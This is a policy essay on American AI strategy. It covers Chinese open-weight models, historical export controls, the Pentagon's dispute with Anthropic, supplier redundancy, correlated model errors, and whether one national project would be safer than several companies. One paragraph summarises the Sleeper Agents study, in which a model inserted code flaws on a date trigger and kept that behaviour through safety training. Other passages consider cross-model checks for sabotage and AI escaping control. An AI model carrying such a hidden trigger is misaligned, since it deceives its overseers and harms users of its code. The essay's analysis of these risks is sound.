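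- DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs.
- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own flagship model, Composer 2, on a model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

The committees' chairmen concluded that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in the United States, and that no American open-weight model matches their combination of price, performance and flexibility. This use is hard to measure. Sales figures don't capture use by Airbnb and DoorDash, which have never paid a Chinese developer. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, but notes that many downloads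 never become products.

The chairmen fear that the United States will have to remove these models later, as it did with Huawei's equipment. DoorDash's answers suggest that this would usually be easier than replacing a radio mast. The company thought one model, embedded in a larger system, might take six months to replace, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Finding all the models in use may be harder than replacing them.

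Airbnb can buy any American model on sale, so export controls did not cause it to use Qwen. The leading American developers keep their weights private mainly for commercial and safety reasons. But a law against publishing American weights would leave companies like Airbnb with even fewer alternatives to Qwen.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the chairmen's 12 recommendations: keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, require an "AI bill of materials" that shows which models a product contains, and start an American open-weight initiative. A ban on Chinese models would scarcely delay China, which often earns nothing from their use, and would raise costs for American companies, so it is a loss by the sum of delays. The case for a ban has to rest on security, for example the risk that a Chinese model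 writes subtly unsafe code. That case is much stronger for a power station than for a restaurant's delivery estimates.

### Security by spreading American AI

Another view is that a country becomes safer by getting as much of the world as possible to depend on its technology. The Trump administration adopted part of this idea in *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025. The plan proposed exporting American chips, models, software and standards together to every country willing to join an American-led alliance, and warned that countries that could not get them would turn to rivals. But it also called for stricter enforcement of export controls on chips.

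In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Jamison (2026) makes the economic case against broad restrictions. More users give a developer more data and feedback, and other companies build software around its models, which attracts still more users. If Washington cuts off foreign customers, they turn to competitors, who then gain these advantages and tend to keep them. Jamison supports denying AI to hostile governments and for military uses, but objects to cutting off everyone else.

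Just Security's article argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI, though they can still delay rivals and raise their costs, particularly in chipmaking. Universities, start-ups and governments that can't afford to train a model will build on open ones, and if American developers stop publishing weights, they will build on Chinese models. Chinese models are already widely used in this way. Other developers have made more than 200,000 models from Qwen. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, adds that cheap open models help Chinese factories and logistics companies adopt AI, and that this use generates data from the physical world that competitors will find hard to copy.

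The obvious objection is that technology that spreads widely also reaches adversaries. More foreign customers for hosted models would give distillers more accounts to hide among, and a developer that publishes its weights gives them to China too. Advocates of exports are right that China would soon have equally good models anyway when the models are well behind the frontier. At the frontier, however, accepting that argument means giving up a lead of several months, which has been useful in computer security.

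When a foreign government runs its hospitals on hosted American models, Washington gains influence, partly because it could cut off access. If Washington does so, or seems likely to, governments will look for models that nobody can switch off. Open-weight models meet that need, so the American AI that foreigners have most reason to trust is also the easiest for China to take. A sensible policy would probably be to publish the weights of older or weaker models and sell hosted access to the best ones, with a firm promise to allies about when that access could end.

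### Satellites after 1999

The United States faced this choice over satellites in the 1990s. Several Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed, and a congressional committee concluded that American companies had helped China improve its rockets while investigating the accidents. Congress responded by moving commercial communications satellites onto the US Munitions List, which covers weapons. From March 1999, an exporter needed a State Department licence even to discuss many technical details with a customer in an allied country.

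European manufacturers began to offer satellites without American parts, and by 2007 China was launching them on its own rockets. A survey that year by the Commerce Department and the Air Force Research Laboratory estimated that the American industry was losing about $600 million a year in foreign sales and spending about $50 million a year to comply with the export rules. Companies supplied these figures and had an incentive to blame the government. The telecommunications crash of 2001 also reduced orders.

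In 2012, the Defense and State departments reported to Congress that most communications satellites could come off the list without harming national security. Most of them did in November 2014, but the ban on exports to China, the actual target, remained. The change removed the part of the rule that had mainly driven away friendly customers. The original rule had some effect even on China, because avoiding American parts was hard. In 2013, one American supplier agreed to pay $8 million over violations that included supplying parts for European satellites sold as free of American parts.

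A satellite operator buys a few large machines and keeps each for about 15 years, whereas a company can replace one hosted model with another in days. AI customers can therefore leave much faster than satellite customers did, but they can also return faster. AI developers also use their own models for research, while building satellites doesn't make it much easier to design better ones. Delays at home may therefore build up in AI in a way that they did not in space.

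### Encryption in the 1990s

Until 1996, American law also treated strong encryption as a weapon. Software companies could generally export encryption only with 40-bit keys, of which there are about a trillion. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 workstations to find one in three and a half hours. Each additional bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys in the American version of Netscape's browser were far beyond any such search.

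Foreign programmers could write strong encryption themselves, because the mathematics was public. In a 1999 survey, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong methods. In a 1996 study for Congress, the National Research Council estimated that US export controls on encryption cost American companies at least a few hundred million dollars a year. In January 2000, the government began letting companies export strong encryption to most customers.

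Some of the harm at home came much later. Programmers had built the weak "export-grade" modes into software around the world, and many servers still supported them decades later. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could make modern browsers and servers use these old modes. Among the million most popular websites, 8.4 percent of those with secure connections were vulnerable to one version of the attack. A closely related flaw affected the websites of the White House and the NSA, the agency the controls were meant to help.

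The gains are harder to see. The National Research Council thought the controls had helped American intelligence read more foreign messages by slowing the spread of strong encryption abroad. It recommended relaxing the controls rather than ending them at once. Nobody outside the agencies can compare the intelligence benefit with the losses.

A small team could write a good encryption program in the 1990s, but a frontier model requires many chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, so restrictions on AI should hold for longer than those on encryption did. AI becomes more like encryption once somebody publishes a model's weights, because foreign users can then download a substitute. Unlike encryption, which mainly protects people, a model good at hacking can be used for either defense or attack.

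### Britain and the McMahon Act

British scientists worked on the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would keep cooperating after the war. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, stopped the United States from sharing nuclear information with any other country. Many members of Congress did not know about the wartime agreement when they voted.

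The act did little to delay the Soviet Union, which already had the design of the American plutonium bomb from spies and tested a copy in August 1949. American officials had expected secrecy to delay the Soviets much longer. A CIA memorandum dated three weeks after the test still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. Britain was poor, and it spent scarce money and scientists on rediscovering what its closest ally already knew. The restriction did the United States little direct harm. In return for limited cooperation, it even got all the uranium from the Belgian Congo for 1948 and 1949, half of which would otherwise have gone to Britain. But it lost several years of British help against the Soviet Union. In 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, Congress changed the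 law so that the two countries could share weapon designs again.

Defenders of the act have one very good argument in the case of Klaus Fuchs, one of the most damaging Soviet spies, who came to Los Alamos with the British team. Including allies creates more ways for secrets to leak, so an alliance that shares model weights would need common security rules.

The act differs from any AI restriction because the American government owned the whole nuclear programme. The government had no foreign customers to lose, and no competitor was ready to sell bombs to the allies it turned away. Britain also had people who had helped build the American bomb, an advantage no ally has with Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. A country shut out of American AI today would find it harder than Britain did to catch up alone, but much easier to buy an alternative from China.

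### When a restriction pays

These cases suggest that a restriction is most likely to lengthen a lead when it has a narrow target. China was the buyer Washington was worried about, so Washington could keep the satellite ban on China and relax the rules for everyone else. The November 2026 rule on rented chips is also fairly narrow, but the June order covered every foreigner.

The rival must also have no good substitute, which is why controls on chipmaking machines have worked much better than the limits on encryption. This condition is also the most likely to change after a rule takes effect. The satellite rules lasted more than 15 years, and the McMahon Act kept nuclear weapon designs from Britain for nearly 12 years, long after both had stopped doing much good. Chinese models have usually caught up with American models in less than a year, so a restriction on a particular model should expire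 within months unless officials can show that the rival still has nothing as good.

Allies that could supply a substitute need to join the restriction, and they will join more willingly if they keep their own access. Fuchs's case is a reason to hold them to the same security standards, but it doesn't justify leaving them out. A restriction on chipmaking machines would fail immediately without the Netherlands. Washington needs no ally's help to restrict a model that only one American company has, but it may need their help with the next restriction.

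Finally, domestic users need exemptions that work from the first day. The June order exempted American citizens only on paper. If officials had drawn up their list of approved organisations before sending the letter, rather than two weeks after, the defenders on that list need not have lost any time.

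## Does a government gain from having several AI suppliers?

A government that buys AI from several companies can keep working if one of them fails or refuses to serve it. This is the most practical argument for having several independently owned companies with frontier models. It became prominent in early 2026, when the US Defense Department got into a dispute with the only company whose model it had on its classified networks.

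### How the Pentagon came to depend on one company

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO 2025). But Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic's Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems, through a partnership with Palantir. The other three companies' models ran only on unclassified systems.

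The dispute began in autumn 2025. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but still refused to allow Claude to be used in lethal weapons that act without human control or in mass surveillance of Americans.

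The Pentagon holds that the law already limits what the military may do and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. Officials told Axios that they could not argue with a company about individual uses before or after an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a memo that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Officials also claimed that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, which Anthropic denied.

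Anthropic believed that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what surveillance could do. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude or stop Claude from answering. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

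On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. This was not yet true on the classified networks. xAI had agreed to the Pentagon's terms for classified work only the day before, and a senior official had admitted to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. Another official, quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), said competing models "are just behind" in specialised government work.

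Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both dangerous and indispensable. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. In early March Hegseth formally applied the label, which bars a company from supplying national security systems even as a subcontractor. Congress created this power in 2010 out of concern about sabotage by adversaries.

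### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that his use of the first law was illegal. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access a copy of Claude running on military systems. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's model. Lin agreed that the department was free to buy its AI from any company it liked.

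In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the use of the second law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not do national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had seen no evidence of malice and called the label a "spectacular overreach" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

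On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court reverses this ruling too, the Pentagon can go on removing Claude and keeping it out of defence work.

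Much of the legal argument concerns future models. Lin found that Anthropic cannot change or switch off a copy of Claude once the military has it. But at the May hearing Katsas pointed out that the department would need a new model within months, and that Anthropic could build its reluctance into that one. The department tests each model before using it, and Lin noted that officials had not explained why those tests would not be enough.

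The tests provide only limited reassurance. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This behavior persisted through standard safety training, so a supplier could probably hide harmful behavior in a model. Because any supplier could do this, the finding better supports comparing several companies' models than banning one company's.

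### What the Pentagon hopes to gain

Michael said at a conference in spring 2026 that the military would "never again" depend on one model (Defense One, *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*). By then the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to use AI on its classified networks. MeriTalk lists them as SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. These agreements don't provide eight frontier models, because Amazon Web Services and Oracle mainly provide data centres and Nvidia mainly provides chips. The Pentagon signed agreements with two of the three companies that lead at the frontier and expelled the third.

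Michael's best argument for having several suppliers is that any one developer might fall behind. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), he says this makes relying on one model a mistake, regardless of Anthropic's refusal. The leading developer changes every few months, and a department with several models already on its networks can switch to the best one. This is probably the most valuable benefit, because it doesn't depend on anything going wrong.

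The Pentagon is too small a customer to make AI companies improve faster by buying from several of them. Its contract with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years, while the company's annual revenue was $14 billion in February. Anthropic and OpenAI would compete just as hard for business customers if the Pentagon bought nothing.

Different models may also suit different tasks. Rand Waldron, an Oracle executive quoted in the same Defense One article, expected that writing code, managing supplies and choosing targets would not all need the same model. Oracle rents out computers that run many companies' models, so it benefits if customers believe this. Michael told reporters that users of Maven, the military's main system for analysing battlefield data, liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He had just spent six months replacing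 Claude, so he had a reason to say that users preferred the alternatives. It is still plausible that different tasks suit different models, since developers' strengths vary by field.

Having several suppliers should also improve a buyer's bargaining position. An official acknowledged to Axios that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for talks with OpenAI, Google and xAI. However, the Pentagon pressured Anthropic mainly through the law. Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic very little, but it told the appeals court that the label could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled business. A government that can do this to a supplier has a strong bargaining position even without a good alternative, though other companies may become warier of depending on its contracts.

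### Who can still say no

A sole supplier can refuse to let a government use its model in a particular way, and the government must then give in, compel it or do without. With four suppliers, the government can ask another. Each additional company therefore makes it harder for any single company to limit what the government does with its model.

People who think an elected government should make such decisions will see this as an advantage. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that commanders can't be sure their tools will work if the supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a future company might set limits that Anthropic's supporters would hate.

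Others see a loss in having several suppliers, because the law may permit things that most people would not want. Anthropic believed that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. Until Congress updates that law, a supplier's refusal may be the only restraint. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater". He was criticizing a competitor at a bad time for his own company, but employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in court, in a personal capacity.

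If one of four companies refuses a government's request, its refusal is mostly symbolic because the government can use the other three. If all four refuse, the refusal is effective, but the companies might break antitrust law by agreeing on it. A limit meant to bind a government with several suppliers therefore has to come from Congress or the courts. Having several suppliers gives the government continuity but removes a check on its power, so whether it is good for the country depends on how well the other checks work.

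### How much do extra suppliers help?

Suppose each supplier is unavailable 5 percent of the time, as would be true of a company that drops out once in ten years and takes six months to replace. If four suppliers fail independently, the chance that all are unavailable at once is 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million, which amounts to about three minutes a year.

Real suppliers share some of their weaknesses. Nuclear safety engineers often model this by assuming that a fraction β of each component's failures disable all similar components at once. With n suppliers, each unavailable with probability p, the chance that none is available is then roughly βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ. The first term is for shared failures and the second is for separate failures that coincide. The table uses p = 0.05 and compares independent suppliers (β = 0) with suppliers for which β = 0.1.

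| Suppliers | None available, if failures are independent | Hours a year | None available, if a tenth of failures hit all at once | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 438 | 0.05 | 438 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 22 | 0.007 | 62 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.005 | 45 |
| 4 | 0.000006 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 44 |

Adding a second supplier removes most of the risk in both cases. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared failures, so going from two suppliers to four only lowers the fraction of time that all of them are unavailable from 0.007 to 0.005. A government would do slightly better to keep two suppliers and halve β, the share of failures they have in common, from a tenth to a twentieth, which lowers the fraction to 0.0048.

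Nobody knows either number for AI companies, and β surely varies with the kind of failure. The formula also assumes that the spare suppliers are ready to take over. In February 2026 the Pentagon had contracts with four companies, but for classified work its situation matched the first row of the table.

What counts as a failure also depends on how the government uses the model. A copy on the military's own servers would keep working if its developer went bankrupt, and would become obsolete only gradually. Hosted access can end the same day, as Anthropic's customers found in June. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that parts of the National Security Agency lost access that month to Anthropic's best model for hacking. The government's continued interest in the Mythos models suggests that no other supplier had one as good. If so,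 other suppliers could not fully make up for the loss.

### How independent are the companies?

The most obvious shared weakness is the data centre. On 18 November 2025 a faulty file at Cloudflare, a company that sits between many websites and their visitors, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time. A customer who had paid for both in case one failed found that neither worked properly. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so this fault would not have reached them. But the Pentagon's main cloud contract has only four providers (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle), so several developers' models may well share one provider's data centres.

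The companies also depend on the same chip factories. OpenAI and xAI have mostly used Nvidia's chips, Google designs its own, and Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. TSMC manufactures all three kinds, mostly in Taiwan. If the island were blockaded, existing models could still run, but no developer could get new chips. Having contracts with several American AI companies would not protect a government from that shortage.

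The suppliers' ownership also overlaps. Google competes with Anthropic but owned about 14 percent of it in 2025, according to court documents. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025. The next month, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Nvidia has also backed OpenAI and xAI. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024 and agreed in 2025 to sell OpenAI $38 billion of computing. Later funding rounds have changed these figures.

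A minority stake doesn't give an investor control of a developer or guarantee the investor's loyalty. The June order against Anthropic followed from a flaw reported by Amazon, one of its investors. The greater danger is that a slump could make Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon cut their spending, and several developers would then lose investors, suppliers and sales partners at the same time. The Pentagon could still run the models it had, but its suppliers might all stop building better ones in the same year.

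Government orders are another common reason agencies lose a supplier. When Trump told agencies to drop Anthropic, the Treasury, the State Department, NASA and others cut it off within days, whether or not they had a replacement. The Pentagon case is an odd example of supplier failure, because the buyer ended the relationship while Anthropic was willing to keep supplying Claude on its existing terms. Having other suppliers made it easier to drop Anthropic, and might also make a government quicker to drop a supplier again.

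Allies are in a worse position. A German ministry that buys from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI has four suppliers under one government, and a single American export order could cut off all of them. For that kind of failure, β in the formula above would be close to 1. A fifth American company would not protect the ministry from such an order, but a French company would help a great deal, even if its model were worse.

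### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Suppliers can also fail together while all their systems are running, if their models give the same wrong answer. A government can use one company's model to check another's for errors, but this works best when the models make different mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues tested whether different models make the same errors, using more than 350 models. They used the models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and a task in which models judged how well CVs matched job advertisements. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but larger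 and more accurate models also tended to make the same errors even when different companies had built them with different designs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers measured how much more two models agree than two independent models of the same accuracy would. Their measure also accounts for how confident each model is in each possible answer. Across 130 models, the mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. In another experiment, models that graded other models' answers gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for differences in ability.

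A second model catches fewer of the first model's errors when the two tend to make the same mistakes, as a made-up example shows. Suppose model A gets 10 percent of questions wrong, and model B answers the same questions so that people can investigate wherever the two disagree. Each question has three wrong answers. If B is also wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of A, it gives the same wrong answer on only about 3 percent of A's errors, so people would catch nearly all of them. Now suppose B is wrong on half of the questions that A gets wrong, and picks A's answer in 60 percent of those cases. Then 30 percent of A's errors go unnoticed. A second model is still well worth having, but the people relying on it may think they are much safer than they are.

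Some of the overlap may come from errors in the tests. Gema and colleagues (2024) checked a sample of questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and estimated that 6.5 percent had an error, such as a wrong answer in the key. When the key is wrong, models that answer correctly appear to share a mistake. This affects the best models most, because they make few real errors. The models in both studies are also old now.

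The overlap extends beyond multiple choice to open-ended requests with many possible good answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers were versions of two ideas, that time is a river or that it is a weaver. This similarity is unsurprising, because developers train their models on much of the same internet text and distillation passes a teacher model's habits to its students. An analyst who gets the same war plan from three companies' models should not count this as three independent opinions.

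Using one company's model to check another's for sabotage is more promising. Two companies' models may make the same mistake because they were trained on the same text, but there is no reason to expect both to contain the same deliberately planted trap. If the Pentagon really feared that Anthropic would tamper with Claude, it could have had other companies' models review Claude's work. Judge Lin found nothing in the record about what less drastic measures the department had considered.

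### What it costs to switch

Having several suppliers keeps a government's service running only if it can switch between them, and switching is slow on classified systems. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months of vetting. The cloud provider and the department also test the security of each new model before anyone may use it for operations. If four suppliers each released a new model every three months, the department would have to test 16 models a year.

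In February, people familiar with the dispute thought the military might need three months or longer to get an equally powerful tool back on its classified networks. Technicians would have to change how data reached the models, rework how it was shared with intelligence agencies, and check that the replacements behaved as expected. Michael was more optimistic in March, according to MeriTalk. He expected the move to be easier because the department was already adopting other systems.

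The move took longer than the six months Hegseth originally ordered, which would have ended on 27 August. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that two later memos each pushed the deadline back, and on 10 September Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved. The Maven work had moved months earlier. The move was quicker than many people feared, but Claude kept running throughout, so the military never had to do without a model. A sudden loss would have been much harder to manage. The department has not published the cost of the change.

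Staff also have to learn how each new model behaves. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* predicted that this would take much longer than removing the software. A model's usefulness also depends on the tools around it. One official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed the military's platform, which did not let users build AI agents or connect a model to their email. Adding another company's model to that platform would not have solved this problem.

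Most of these costs are for preparation, so a government has to pay them before it knows whether it will need the second supplier. Giving that supplier part of the everyday work is the surest way to keep it ready, because the connections, tests and staff skills then stay up to date. The Pentagon would probably get more continuity from two good models in separate data centres, with regular practice in moving work between them, than from eight signed agreements.

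## Is one national project safer than several companies?

A government with four AI suppliers can keep working if three of them fail. But all four must guard their models successfully to keep them secret from a rival state, because the rival needs to steal from only one. The four may also skimp on safety to beat one another. Some people would therefore prefer a single project, in which one organisation does all the country's frontier development. Their opponents mostly fear what the people running it could do with so much power.

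### From a new Manhattan Project to public shares

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as humans at every kind of mental work. The commission wanted multiyear government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating for the industry's supplies, which makes manufacturers fill those orders before anyone else's. The wartime Manhattan Project also relied on private contractors, but one general, Leslie Groves, directed them all. The commission's measures were less centralised, because they would have paid several companies to go faster without putting anyone in charge of the whole effort.

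Two years later, private companies still build all the leading American models. The closest government effort to a national project is the Genesis Mission, which the White House (2025) called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It aims to use AI in science rather than to build AGI. The Department of Energy hopes it will double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

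In 2026 politicians began to discuss public ownership of the companies instead. Cappelletti (2026), in *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI companies*, reports that Senator Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Sanders expected the tax to create a fund of nearly $7 trillion under an independent commission. The money would go to dividends, housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

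Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, privately told Sanders that the public should hold shares but that he couldn't support 50 percent (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public…*). President Trump, whose administration had taken 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, liked the idea of a partnership with the public. By July, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*).

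None of these plans would merge the companies. If the government owned half of every leading developer, with voting rights, there would still be several developers, but they would share a dominant owner and be less independent than they looked. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, goes further, arguing that oligarchs should not control what amounts to a weapon of mass destruction. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every technological revolution brings similar demands for central control. Even full nationalisation could leave several laboratories running separately, so merging them would be a further decision.

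In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal propose keeping the private AI developers and adding a public one. They want the government to own data centres, employ AI specialists and train its own models. They worry about depending on private owners, and cite Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellites that Ukraine relied on in the war. They would also regulate private AI like a public utility. Chip makers, cloud providers and model developers might have to stay separate, much as American law once banned railways from owning coal companies whose goods they carried.

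A rule like that would partly address the overlapping ownership among today's AI suppliers. A public model would also give the government an alternative that no company could withdraw. But building one would cost far more than the government was planning to spend. Sitaraman and Pascal considered one Energy Department programme promising, but its budget request was $455 million, which might have paid for one frontier model that would have been out of date within months. A public laboratory would also probably not refuse a government request the way Anthropic did.

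### What changes when several projects become one

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, compares the two options more directly. They call development centralised if only one project does pre-training, whether the government has merged the others into it or shut them down, so strict regulation of several companies doesn't count. They ask how centralising would affect racing, security against theft, and the concentration of power.

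A single project would probably reduce racing among American developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside it could still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies anyway. The effect on the race with China is uncertain. Pooling the companies' chips might speed up American work and lengthen the American lead, which would give the country more time to stop and check its systems. But bureaucracy might slow the project down, and China might respond by centralising its own work or even blockading Taiwan. A project that politicians had created to beat China would also find it hard to pause, however large its lead.

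They are again unsure about security, and are most confident that one project would concentrate power. For that reason, their best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad", but they call this very uncertain and describe the post as a rough research note. They say they could be wrong if, for example, a government can secure one project but not several, or cannot regulate a race between companies. They put the risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control at under 10 percent, and admit that a much higher risk might outweigh their concern about power.

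Davidson and Hadshar think the number of projects matters less than how well they are designed. That is sensible advice for an official who has to work with whichever arrangement exists. It is less useful to an official choosing between arrangements, because some dangers, most clearly theft, depend on the number of projects.

### The arithmetic of theft

Suppose each project has a probability p of having its model weights stolen by a rival in some period, and that the thefts are independent. With n projects, the chance that the rival steals from at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses an invented figure of p = 10 percent. Its last column shows how safe each project would have to be for the country's total risk to be no higher than with a single project.

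| Projects | Chance of at least one theft, if each has a 10% risk | Risk each could have for the total to stay at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 27% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 34% | 2.6% |

Four companies would each have to cut their risk of theft by about three-quarters to match one project, because a thief needs to succeed at only one of them. Having four companies makes theft much more likely, even though it makes a complete interruption of supply very unlikely, since all four would have to fail at once.

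A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post gave an example in which thieves have to divide their efforts. If a single project faced a 50 percent risk of theft and three separate projects faced 33 percent each, the chance of at least one theft would still rise to 70 percent. Each of the three would have to reduce its risk to 21 percent to match the single project. Companies also differ in how much they care about security, and a thief can choose the most careless.

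Assuming that thefts are independent makes several projects look somewhat worse than they are. If all four companies used software with the same flaw, thefts from them would tend to happen together. The chance of at least one theft would then be lower than 34 percent, though the thief would get more. The table also treats every theft as equally bad. A rival that steals from the third-best developer gets a model that may be months behind the leader's, while a thief inside a merged project would find the best model and everyone's research methods in one place.

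A national project might also attract stronger attacks. Davidson and Hadshar argue that if Washington put all its resources into one effort, Beijing would conclude that AGI mattered enormously and try harder and sooner to steal it. A commenter objected that models are worth stealing for what they can do, so projects should be compared at equal levels of ability. The reply was that even then, a national effort would be a stronger signal to Beijing than a company's product. That reply is weaker now than it was in 2024, because Beijing hardly needs a signal when American agencies are accusing six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale.

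A single project does not guarantee secrecy either. The Manhattan Project had army guards, censored mail and strict rules about who could know what, but at least three people at Los Alamos (Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass) still passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. A crash programme also hires a lot of people, which gives foreign agencies more potential recruits. In an example from the discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's post, three laboratories with 100 staff each become a national project with 1,000, more than three times as many people.

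The best counterargument is that the state can help guard several companies. The same discussion includes an estimate, in defence of the post, that the US government could bring two to five projects up to security level 4, and perhaps level 5. Much of the government's help, such as vetting staff and warning of foreign operations, costs less for each additional company once the systems are in place. But the companies probably haven't reached those levels yet. On secrecy alone, one project is probably better than four, and the case for four depends on the government being willing to impose much stricter security than exists today.

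### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed mathematically how competition could make developers careless. In their model, chance gives each of n teams a capability between 0 and some maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster equally bad for everybody.

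A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, and if e is 1, it considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

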